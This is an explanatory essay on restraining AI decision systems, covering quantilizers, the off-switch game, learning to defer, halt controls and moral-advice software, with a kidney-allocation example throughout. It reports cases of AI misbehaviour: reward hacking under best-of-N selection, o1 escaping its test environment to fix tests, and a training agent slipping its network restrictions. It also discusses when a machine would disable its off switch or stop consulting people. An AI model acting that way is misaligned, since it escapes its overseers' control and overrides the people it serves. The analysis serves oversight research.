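The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution has a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100. The faulty plan reaches this limit because all the harm lies in the top 1%. If harm were unrelated to the score, the risk would stay at about 1 in 10,000.

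The designer does not need to list the possible harms, because the bound holds for all of them. Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. A guarantee against every possible harm must cover harms that only one action causes, so no action can have a probability above γ(*a*)/q. A quantilizer gets the most utility under that cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1.

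A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of the work. The broader idea of staying close to a trusted policy is already common in AI. For instance, when companies train chatbots on people's ratings, they usually penalise the model for differing too much from an earlier version of itself.

Quantilizing also partly addresses the worry that a limited machine might delegate its work to an unlimited one. If competent people would almost never do this, it has a tiny probability in the base distribution, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q.

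### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If the base carries a risk of 1 in 50, the limit for q = 0.01 is 2, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, then asks where trusted distributions would come from.

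Transplant doctors' past decisions are an obvious source for the base, but they include past mistakes. *When to use quantilization*, by Ryan Carey, assumes that people specifying a goal may forget some failures but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. This may not hold for a hospital that has neglected a group of patients for years without noticing, because the neglect would be common in the base but missing from the utility function.

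The cap also applies to unexpectedly good plans. If coordinators would think of an excellent new plan only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will recommend it at most once in 10,000 recommendations.

Repeated use also increases the risk. If each decision carries a risk of up to 1 in 100, then 100 separate decisions could cause one disaster on average. The danger grows much faster when steps build on one another. Suppose a harmful plan needs three unusual steps, and the base takes each of them 1 time in 100, so that it takes all three 1 time in a million. A machine that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 could take all three every time, if each harmful step scored highest at that point. Quantilizing once over complete plans with the same q would limit the risk to 1 in 10,000, but this requires a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is much harder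 to obtain than one over single decisions.

Users can also undo the limit by doing the maximising themselves. A coordinator does this by asking for another plan until the score looks impressive, or by taking the top plan when the screen lists all 100 kept plans with their scores.

### Tests of weaker optimisation

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a form of quantilising in a small grid world. The grid had one, two or four tiles that gave a reward of 0.9, and a faulty tile that appeared to give 1 but was really worth 0. Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions earn the most reward, spent almost all of a million steps on the faulty tile. A quantilising agent, which chose at random among tiles above a reward threshold, had a similar observed reward but a much higher true reward.

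Its results also varied much more. An agent that picks at random among the high-scoring tiles will choose the faulty one a fifth of the time if there are four good tiles, but half the time if there is only one. The best threshold changed with the number of good tiles, which a designer may not know in advance.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/N, because taking N samples can make any given answer at most N times as likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how the true quality of answers changes as this selection gets stronger. Quality may rise or fall throughout, or fall before it rises. It may also rise until a "hacking threshold" and then fall, even as the scores keep improving. The paper develops ways to balance a high score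 against staying close to the model's ordinary answers.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. It proves that this improves on best-of-N in a simplified mathematical setting. A kidney program could similarly mark down plans unlike any in its records, though it would also mark down good new ideas.

Someone has to measure true quality on a sample of cases to find the point where searching harder starts to make the results worse, and in moral decisions this again requires careful human judgement. The finding may not hold for a stronger machine. *Embedded Agency* argues that some of the ways a measure can diverge from what people want tend to appear only at higher levels of optimisation.

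### Why advisers tend to become agents

Even if a limited adviser works well, its users may prefer a machine that acts. As Branwen puts it, people want to be at their destination more than they want good directions. Human checks also take time. If they account for half the time a trading system needs per decision, no improvement to the software can more than double its speed.

People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Branwen writes that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

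Branwen adds that agents should be better than tools at thinking as well as acting, because they can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. An agent can also behave like a tool by only communicating, so with enough training it should do at least as well as one.

This can happen even without competition. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described routinely writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once their answers are reliable.

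The spread of AI agents has largely borne out the economic argument. By late 2026 AI models were working as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it. It also argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not the engineers want this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

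The success of agents in software does not mean that every advisory system will become an agent. Programmers can often test a program and undo a bad change, but a transplant is hard to undo. Automating a doctor's decision may also save little time. If 12 hours pass between a kidney offer and the operation, and the doctor spends 30 minutes of that deciding, removing the doctor from the decision would shorten the process by only about 4%.

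A choice between two patients also differs from chess in having no agreed measure of success, so the doctor can still contribute after the machine has become better at forecasting. A hospital could, however, decide in advance how much weight to give a younger patient's survival and have the machine apply that weight to every case.

### Requiring limits, and the influence of advice

Regulators or hospitals can limit a machine to giving advice even when an agent would be cheaper. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Karnofsky favoured security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. One commenter objected that these would rely on voluntary compliance once any student could afford the computing power. Limits are easier to enforce in transplantation, where hospitals and surgeons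 must carry out the machine's plans, than in markets where firms compete with rivals that have removed people from their decisions.

Such a rule has to cover the whole system, not just the model. A program that only recommends kidney plans becomes part of an agent once a technician connects its output to the software that books the operations.

Banning a machine from acting also does not remove its influence. Branwen points out that Google Maps changes traffic because so many drivers follow its directions, and that it can worsen congestion by sending each driver along whichever route looks best for that driver. The software in the US transplant trial made no decisions, but it also influenced doctors.

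The person's check reduces the risk only if they catch bad advice. In the kidney exchange example, the quantilizer recommends the faulty plan 1 time in 100. If the coordinator catches it four times out of five, the plan still gets through 1 time in 500, which is 20 times as often as coordinators would have picked it without the machine. The coordinator may well catch it less often, because the error that gave the plan its high score also makes it look good to them.

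## When the machine should hand the decision to a person

Having a person check everything a machine does wastes much of that person's attention. With deferral, the machine makes some decisions itself and passes the rest to a person. To choose which ones to pass on, it has to estimate both its own chance of being wrong and the person's.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine that could disable its own off switch does better to leave it working. The machine aims only to maximise a person's utility, but is uncertain what that utility is because people cannot write down their values completely.

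Suppose the kidney program can book operations and plans to give the kidney to patient B. Let U be how good the plan is by the doctor's values. Only the doctor knows U. The program can act by booking the operation without asking, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can wait by telling the doctor about the plan and letting the doctor either allow it, which yields U, or press the off switch, which yields 0.

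A doctor who judges perfectly allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore produces U or 0, whichever is larger. The program does not know U, so it averages over the possibilities:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than either, and it is strictly better than both if the program assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Here the information is the doctor's answer, which reveals whether U is positive.

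Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth three times as much as acting because the doctor removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. This works only if the doctor's answer depends on U. If the plan were instead stopped by a lightning strike that was equally likely to hit good and bad plans, waiting would have no such benefit. With a 50% chance of a strike, it would be worth 1, less than acting.

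The advantage of asking shrinks as the program becomes more confident. If the plan is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5, so a doctor with perfect judgement adds only 0.5, compared with 4 before. The game leaves out the delay and the doctor's time. If these would lower the payoff by more than 0.5, the program does better to act without asking.

### People who make mistakes

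Now suppose the doctor gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan gets through with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. In the example with probability 0.6, this gives:

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Acting is still worth 2, so waiting loses its advantage at *e* = 0.4. With probability 0.95, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e* and acting is worth 9, so the break-even point falls to *e* = 0.05. In both cases, the break-even point equals the program's own chance of being wrong. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, waiting for a person is better than acting on a confident program's plan only if the person errs less often than the program.

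Higher stakes can change this. If a bad plan loses 100 instead of 10 and the program is still 95% sure, acting is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5*e*, where *e* is the doctor's error rate. The program should then ask any doctor who errs less than about 34% of the time. So when a decision could go very badly, it can be better for even a confident machine to consult a fallible person, provided the machine has estimated the possible loss correctly.

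The program's confidence also has to be justified. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to a plan being good when the true figure is 0.6, and the doctor errs 10% of the time. It calculates that asking is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct.

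In simulations where a machine received a noisy signal of what its user wanted, it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. For example, a kidney program with 10,000 possible plans needs some information about the doctor's values to pick one worth proposing.

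Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The probability that this person allows the plan is:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

This is the same curve as the logit model for choices between kidney patients, with β measuring how unreliable the person is. If β is 10, the person errs 27% of the time when 10 is at stake but only 5% of the time when 30 is. If the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of acting and switching off is:

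advantage = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the machine's best guess)

The slope measures how quickly approval becomes more likely as the plan gets better. More uncertainty about U and a more responsive person both favour waiting. If the person tends to stop better plans more often than worse ones, so that the slope is negative on average, the machine should not wait.

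This pattern of mistakes fits a doctor who hesitates between two close options, but not one who lacks a crucial fact. A doctor who doesn't know about an infection may approve a disastrous plan as readily as a slightly disappointing one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's estimate of what it should do is good enough and the toddler could not recognise or respond to a driving fault.

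Few people would object in the toddler's case, but a machine could apply the same reasoning to adults. Suppose a program treats it as certain that 95% of its plans are good, and a doctor stops 12% of them. The program would calculate that at least 7% of the doctor's answers are mistakes. That is above the 5% break-even point, so by this calculation the program should stop asking. But if 12% of the plans are bad, the doctor may have been right every time. The program needs evidence of the doctor's reliability besides how often the doctor disagrees with it.

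The game is also limited to a single decision and to a machine whose only source of information about U is the person's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn more about the person's values, and then decide for itself whether to act.

### Too trusting or too cautious

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed the assumptions about normal distributions and a particular pattern of mistakes. It treated an unreliable person as someone who sometimes plays with the correct utility function and sometimes with its exact opposite. This covers every kind of mistake in a choice between allowing and stopping, since the only way to be wrong is to pick the other option.

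They showed that the machine's best move depends on just five numbers: the probability *p* that the plan is good, the average gain *g* from a good plan, the average loss *l* from a bad one, and the person's reliability with each kind of plan. Let *a* be the probability that the person allows a good plan and *b* the probability that they stop a bad one. Then:

value of waiting = *p* × *a* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) × *l*

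Subtracting the value of acting, *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, leaves:

advantage over acting = (1 − *p*) × *b* × *l* − *p* × (1 − *a*) × *g*

The machine should wait for a person's decision rather than act when the losses the person would prevent exceed the gains the person would block. Three hypothetical doctors illustrate this for the program that is 95% sure, where acting gains 10 if the program is right and loses 10 if it is wrong.

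| | Allows good plans | Stops bad plans | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 9.00 |
| Trusting but alert | 100% | 80% | 9.40 |
| Very cautious | 90% | 100% | 8.55 |

Acting without asking is worth 9, the same as asking the doctor who approves everything. That doctor signs every plan, so the patients get the same treatment as if nobody had been asked. People with strong automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, come close to behaving like this doctor.

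The program scores higher by leaving out the very cautious doctor, even though this doctor catches every bad plan. Good plans are 19 times as common as bad ones, so blocking a tenth of them lowers the score more than stopping all the bad ones raises it. A hospital might still prefer to include the cautious doctor, perhaps because it distrusts the 95% estimate or thinks a bad transplant is much worse than a missed one. If the program's calculation does not reflect those views, the program would not consult the doctor.

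### Learning when to defer

In the off-switch game, the machine starts with beliefs about its own reliability and the person's. Methods from a branch of machine learning called *learning to defer* estimate both from records. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the idea of training a predictor together with a rule for passing on cases goes back to 2016 work by Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri. David Madras and colleagues added human experts' decisions to the calculation in 2018.

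*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) sets out the basic version. A model predicts the answer to each case, and a selector decides whether to use that prediction or ask a human expert. During training, each case adds to a total loss, which the system tries to make as small as possible:

- if the model answers, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one
- if the expert answers, the loss is α for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, plus a fixed cost δ for asking

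Here α and δ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Suppose the task is to predict whether a transplanted kidney will still work after a year, α is 1 and δ is 0.05. For a patient whose records resemble thousands of others, the model errs 4% of the time and the doctor 10%. The expected loss is 0.04 if the model answers and 0.15 if the doctor does, so the system uses the model's prediction. For a patient with a rare disease, the model errs 30% of the time and the doctor 12%. The expected losses are 0.30 and 0.17, so the system defers to the doctor.

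A selector based only on the model's confidence would hand over every case where that confidence was low, including cases that doctors find even harder. Learning to defer compares how well the model and the doctor are likely to do on each case. Training the model and the selector together can also let the model specialise in cases that people handle badly, because its mistakes on the cases it hands over do not count in training.

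Minimising this loss directly is impractical because a tiny change in the model can abruptly flip an answer from right to wrong. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute and try to prove that a low substitute loss means a low real loss. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) splits the problem into estimating how likely each possible answer is and how likely each expert is to be right on the case. It proves that its substitute loss is lowest exactly when all these estimates are correct, and that the size of any errors in them limits how far the final system can fall short.

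Recent work also considers experts' working conditions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass questions to experts who have limited capacity and whose answers arrive late. The system learns only from the cases it defers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose accuracy changes over time, and other researchers have taken fatigue into account. A transplant doctor who has answered 40 queries since midnight may no longer be the best person to ask, even if their record over the past year is excellent.

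In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the system instead learns to correct the expert's answers. This makes sense if the aim is an accurate forecast, since a doctor who always overestimates survival by five percentage points still provides useful information. But the doctor is then supplying data to a machine that still makes the decision.

### No answer key for moral cases

These methods need to know which answers were right. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), for instance, the penalty for deferring to an expert is typically described as the expert's error rate, measured against a known label. A hospital can eventually label a forecast of whether a transplanted kidney will be working after a year, but it has no way to look up whether patient A should have received the kidney instead of patient B.

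A designer can replace the missing label with, for example, the doctor's own choice, but then the doctor is right by definition. The loss from deferring is just the penalty for asking, δ, and the system keeps a case whenever its chance of mispredicting the doctor is below δ. With δ = 0.05, it would ask only when it was less than 95% sure what the doctor would say. This is a reasonable way to save the doctor's time, but it gives no protection against the doctor's prejudices, which the system would reproduce without asking. The doctor may also answer differently on another day, as people in the kidney surveys often did on difficult pairs.

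Alternatively, the designer could use the majority view of a panel. If 53% of the panel favours patient A, a doctor who chooses B counts as wrong, and the system learns to send such cases to someone else. It would treat a thoughtful dissenter the same as a careless doctor. Over time, it would increasingly send controversial cases to doctors who agree with the majority, even though dissenting arguments are most useful in these cases.

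Learning to defer is therefore better suited to deciding who should make the medical forecast than to deciding who should judge between the patients. For the second task, it can find cases where people disagree or where their choices are hard to predict, but it cannot determine whether asking a person makes the answer morally better. The off-switch game has a related difficulty, because it assumes that U is a definite number and that the person at least roughly knows whether it is positive.

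### Hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang gives another reason for handing over a decision, which is that the choice is hard. She thinks machines should recognise hard choices, in which the options can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. Typically, each is better in some respects and they are similar in overall value, as with becoming a doctor or an architect, or living in the city or the country.

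Philosophers have long used a small improvement to distinguish parity from equality. If two careers were exactly equally good, adding $100 a year to the architect's salary would make architecture the better choice. But most people torn between the two would still be torn after the raise. This reaction fits parity but not a single utility number for each career, because either one number is already larger or the two are equal and any increase breaks the tie.

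Chang contrasts hard choices with three situations in which she thinks a person may flip a coin. Under uncertainty, the person is choosing between two black boxes. If the options cannot be compared at all, the choice falls outside the scope of rational choice. If the relevant concept is vague, the person may sharpen it arbitrarily in either direction. She holds that in a hard choice, the relation between the options never makes a coin flip permissible, though there may be outside reasons for one, such as saving time.

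In her wider work on hard choices, she argues that the options are still comparable, so the choice remains a matter for reason, but the reasons the options supply do not settle it. A person, unlike a coin, can then commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to architecture can make it the better career for them and become an architect in a fuller sense than someone who chose it by tossing a coin. A machine that breaks the tie at random, or by a hidden weight, takes away the person's chance to commit.

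Her claim about uncertainty seems too broad. A choice between a 95% and a 70% chance of survival is uncertain, but nobody should flip a coin over it. The comparison with black boxes fits only when a person has no information that favours either option, and decision analysis exists largely because people usually have some. But her case for treating parity separately does not depend on this point.

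Chang rejects a rule that machines may only assist human decision makers. She doubts that any government could enforce it worldwide and points out that algorithms already decide who qualifies for a mortgage. Under her proposal, machines could settle many ordinary choices, and people would be in the loop for the hard ones. People would have a smaller role than if a doctor had to approve every kidney allocation, but their role would not depend on making fewer mistakes than the machine, because hard choices have no correct answer.

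### Whether a machine can detect parity

A program that adds up weighted features will never report parity, because its scores are single numbers. It could use a range of weights instead. In the earlier example with invented weights, patient A gains more years of life and has two children, but patient B has waited five years longer. If each year of waiting has a weight of 0.15, A scores 0.85 higher, but if the weight is 0.35, B scores 0.15 higher. If the doctor considers every weight in that range reasonable, the program has no basis for ranking one patient above the other.

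The program can also run the small-improvement test. Giving A one more year of life adds 0.10 to A's score, so A now leads by 0.95 at one end of the range of weights and B leads by 0.05 at the other. The improvement does not settle the choice, as it would if the patients were equal. The program could hand this case to a person and settle any case in which every reasonable weight gives the same result.

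But a doctor who believes there is one correct weight but does not know it, or who finds the concept of "greatest need" vague, would produce the same pattern. On Chang's account, a coin flip is permissible in those situations but not in a hard choice, so the program would have to identify why the doctor is undecided, which it cannot do from behaviour alone. Asking for reasons might help, though some people in the kidney interviews were still forming their views as they talked.

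A designer can tolerate some of this confusion. If the program hands over a case that is merely uncertain, the doctor loses a few minutes and may learn something useful. If it settles a hard choice by itself, nobody notices that there was a choice to make. So when delay would do little harm, the program should treat unresolved cases as hard ones. Someone still has to choose the width of the range, because the program will send the doctor nearly every case if the range is wide and hide most of the disagreement if it is narrow.

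### Whether the kidney case is a hard choice

Patients A and B fit Chang's description well. Each has the stronger claim in some respects, doctors can compare them, and one more year of life does not obviously settle the choice between them. Chang also lists distributing healthcare resources among the decisions that technology might help governments make.

Commitment is harder to apply to allocating kidneys than to choosing a career. Someone who commits to architecture is shaping their own life, but a doctor who commits to patient A is deciding whether patient B gets a kidney. B could fairly ask why the doctor's commitment should count as a reason against giving them the kidney. Doctors at neighbouring hospitals could also make opposite commitments and so treat similar patients differently.

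A coin flip has some merit here, because it gives both patients the same chance and leaves no room for favouritism. Fairness to the patients may be one of the outside reasons Chang allows for, so this does not refute her. But showing that the options are on a par is not enough to rule out a lottery when the options are people with competing claims.

Her proposal works better for setting policy than for deciding individual cases. Whether a transplant service should favour patients who have waited longer or those who would gain more years of life may be a hard choice, but a public body can commit to an answer, publish it and apply it to everyone. The program can then follow the policy in most cases without asking a doctor. A doctor would still be needed for patients whose situation the public body did not foresee.

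### Stopping a machine that does not ask

All these approaches rely on the machine to recognise when to hand over a decision. A machine that is overconfident, rates its users' judgement as poor or fails to recognise a hard choice will carry on without consulting them. Researchers have tried to design machines that are indifferent to being switched off, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the best result so far left the machine with no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off. People therefore also need a way to stop the machine that does not depend on its judgement.

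AI companies have begun to build such controls for their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the safeguards the company uses from training to release, including a central halt order for research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind that order, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or end a job. The system also stops output if it fails, so that models do not keep running unsupervised.

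A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that OpenAI's halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models and works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into their own program. The 35-second delay occurs because the infrastructure temporarily stores its permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The company's internal safety group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

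The halt order puts people on the loop, because the model keeps running until someone intervenes. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop it, and that decision can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human delay for violations that software can detect, but no monitor can detect a morally bad kidney allocation in the same way.

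A hospital could copy the basic design by putting the stop in the booking system, outside the program that ranks the patients. A transplant coordinator would then have hours rather than seconds to use it. But a kidney deteriorates while people argue, whereas the off-switch game assumes that stopping is always worth 0. The hospital would need a fallback, such as offering the organ to the next patient under the ordinary allocation rules, so that a doctor who doubts the machine can stop it without wasting the kidney.

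## Software that gives moral advice

When a program refers a hard case to a doctor, other software could help the doctor decide what to do. Philosophers have proposed several designs, which differ in what the user tells the program, what the program gives back, and who does the moral reasoning.

### Three designs

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose a program that tells users what they ought to do according to their own values. People often fall short of those values because they lack time or facts. A shopper who cares about animals, for instance, may be unable to find out which eggs are really free range. The program would gather the facts, apply the user's criteria and recommend an option, perhaps with a ranking of the others. It could learn the criteria by eliciting the user's preferences. Users without a worked-out view could choose a version prepared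 by, say, Catholic or utilitarian experts.

The proposal adapts philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of the *ideal observer*. In Firth's theory, calling something right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. The observer is also impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the impartiality, dispassion and consistency but drop the single standard for everyone. Their program's advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A panel of moral experts would add a few basic filters, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal.

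The Socratic assistant, which O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, credit to Lara and Deckers, leaves more of the work to the user. The user proposes an answer, and the program tests it in conversation by asking for reasons, checking facts and pointing out contradictions. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, report that Lara and Deckers object to programs that recommend an option mainly because they make users too passive, leaving them to decide only whether to accept the advice.

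In *Moral Orthoses*, Dorobantu and Wilks (2019) suggest a separate program that would accompany a person or a machine and offer explanations of why they acted as they did. The name comes from medicine, where an orthosis is an external device, such as a leg brace, that supports a body part rather than replacing it. Dorobantu and Wilks argue that people need such explanations as much as machine-learning systems do, because people have poor access to their own motives. The program would learn about its user through years of conversation. However, its explanations could be convincing without being true. A doctor who was tired and chose patient A because A was first on the list might accept the explanation that they did so because of A's children.

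| Design | What the user provides | What the program returns | Who does the moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial moral adviser | Values, or answers about sample cases | A recommendation or ranking | Mostly the program |
| Socratic assistant | A provisional answer and reasons | Questions and objections | Mostly the user |
| Moral orthosis | A history of choices and conversations | Possible explanations of a choice | The program explains, the user judges |

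The timing of the help also matters. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish *preparatory* assistance, which comes before a person faces a case, from *on-the-spot* assistance. A transplant doctor could prepare by working through old cases with a program that points out where they weighed waiting time heavily and where they ignored it. When a kidney offer is about to expire, the program could instead remind the doctor of a factor they usually consider, or warn them that they have slept only four hours. Preparation leaves the doctor to make the decision unaided, but it can influence every later decision if it changes the doctor's values.

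### The kidney case in two of the designs

With the invented weights from the earlier example, an artificial moral adviser recommends patient A, by 2.95 to 2.10. It could also show where the 0.85 lead comes from. A gains 0.80 each from eight extra years of life and from having two children, while B gains 0.75 from waiting five years longer. The doctor may be surprised that the children make so much difference. If they decide on reflection that children should not count, A's lead shrinks to 0.05.

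Giubilini and Savulescu think surprises like this are one of the design's strengths because they push users towards *reflective equilibrium*, in which people have adjusted their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. But the program does not require users to reflect, so a busy doctor can simply read "Patient A" and book the operation.

A Socratic assistant starts from the doctor's own answer. Suppose the doctor says that A should get the kidney because of A's children. The program asks whether B looks after anyone, since the record lists no dependants other than children. It also asks why the doctor put waiting time first in a similar case last month. The doctor phones the ward, learns that B cares for a disabled brother, and now has to decide whether adult dependants count. The weighted sum had no term for adult dependants. But the conversation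 takes 20 minutes and may end without a decision.

Questions can steer people too. If the program always asks about dependants and never about waiting time, the doctor will think more about dependants and may still feel the conclusion is entirely their own. Someone therefore has to choose the questions as carefully as the other program's designers choose its features.

### Values that do not stay fixed

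Liu and colleagues object that an artificial moral adviser assumes each user has one stable set of values and treats any departure from it as an error. They cite evidence that people construct their preferences when they need them, based on the situation and the available options. If so, users are never free of bias when they enter their "true" values. Views also change with events, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, and users may notice the change only after acting on outdated advice. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as a useful part of moral thinking because people have to respond to new situations.

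Giubilini and Savulescu's design allows for some change, since the program could ask which criteria matter on each occasion and users could revise their principles after advice they find hard to accept. The kidney survey that repeated the same questions over two weeks also suggests that the problem arises mostly in hard cases. A program with fixed weights would work well in easy cases, but its advice in hard ones would depend on the day the doctor entered the weights.

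Flexibility also has a drawback when the decision affects other people. If a doctor's weights shift between Monday and Thursday, Thursday's patient may not get a kidney that an identical patient would have received on Monday. A hospital can reasonably want the same weights on both days, even if no doctor's mind works that way. Fixed values are therefore easier to defend in a published allocation policy than in one person's private choices.

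The basic filters raise a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues point out that a filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that their filters would sometimes give the wrong result, for example when killing an attacker is the only way to save many lives, but they expect such cases to be rare. Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day. In transplantation, a filter against favouring patients by age would conflict with considering how many years of life each patient would gain.

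### Advice that agrees with the user

A program that applies the user's values can also make those values look better supported than they are. A doctor who is prejudiced against heavy drinkers would get advice that reflects the same prejudice but is backed by a calculation. Liu and colleagues compare the user to a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who could not decide whether to go to war or stay at home. Sartre argued that people who choose an adviser already have a good idea of what the advice will be. Someone who picks the Catholic version of the program over the utilitarian one is in much the same position.

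Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the program would report consequences the user had overlooked, suggest other moral views and sometimes give unwelcome advice. For example, a committed utilitarian might learn that they ought to give most of their income to charity. But Giubilini and Savulescu admit that users would judge the advice by the same criteria that produced it. A user who dislikes the advice can also change the settings until the program gives advice they like.

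Companies have a reason to make this problem worse, because people trust advisers who agree with them. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) report four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They gave their own view, then read advice from either a human or an AI adviser. Whether they agreed with the advice predicted their trust much more strongly than whether the adviser was human.

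Participants nevertheless trusted the AI less than a human who gave identical advice, and would have blamed someone more for following the AI's advice. Even when they agreed with the AI, they were less confident that they would agree with it again than they were with a human. Utilitarian advice, which aims for the greatest total good, also reduced trust once the researchers accounted for agreement, whether it came from a person or a machine. A program that ranks patients by years of life gained could meet the same distrust, though the effect might be weaker because choosing between two patients does not involve killing anyone.

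A program's tone can also affect how people judge it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In serious cases, they saw more moral agency in a chatbot that sounded competent. A company could therefore make its program seem more trustworthy without improving the advice.

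O'Neill and colleagues argue that no program can be fully personal, because its makers choose which options it considers and the order in which it presents them. Users cannot easily detect this influence. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, add that a company might nudge users towards choices that benefit it or its partners. They suggest certification and a detailed justification for each recommendation. Justifications would help a doctor notice that the program had given a consideration a strange weight, but they would not reveal an option that the program never displayed.

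A personal adviser also needs a detailed record of its user's moral views, and O'Neill and colleagues consider this kind of record unusually sensitive. Employers, landlords and governments might want to see it. A rejected patient's lawyer might too, if the record showed how much the doctor discounted older patients.

### How far moral advice changes people's judgements

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people follow inconsistent moral advice from a chatbot. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Each participant in an online experiment then read one of these answers and judged one of two dilemmas. In the first, a person can switch a runaway trolley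 onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, a person can stop the trolley only by pushing a stranger off a bridge. Some participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a human moral adviser.

The advice influenced judgements in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. About 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements participants thought they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read. They had apparently adopted the chatbot's position as their own.

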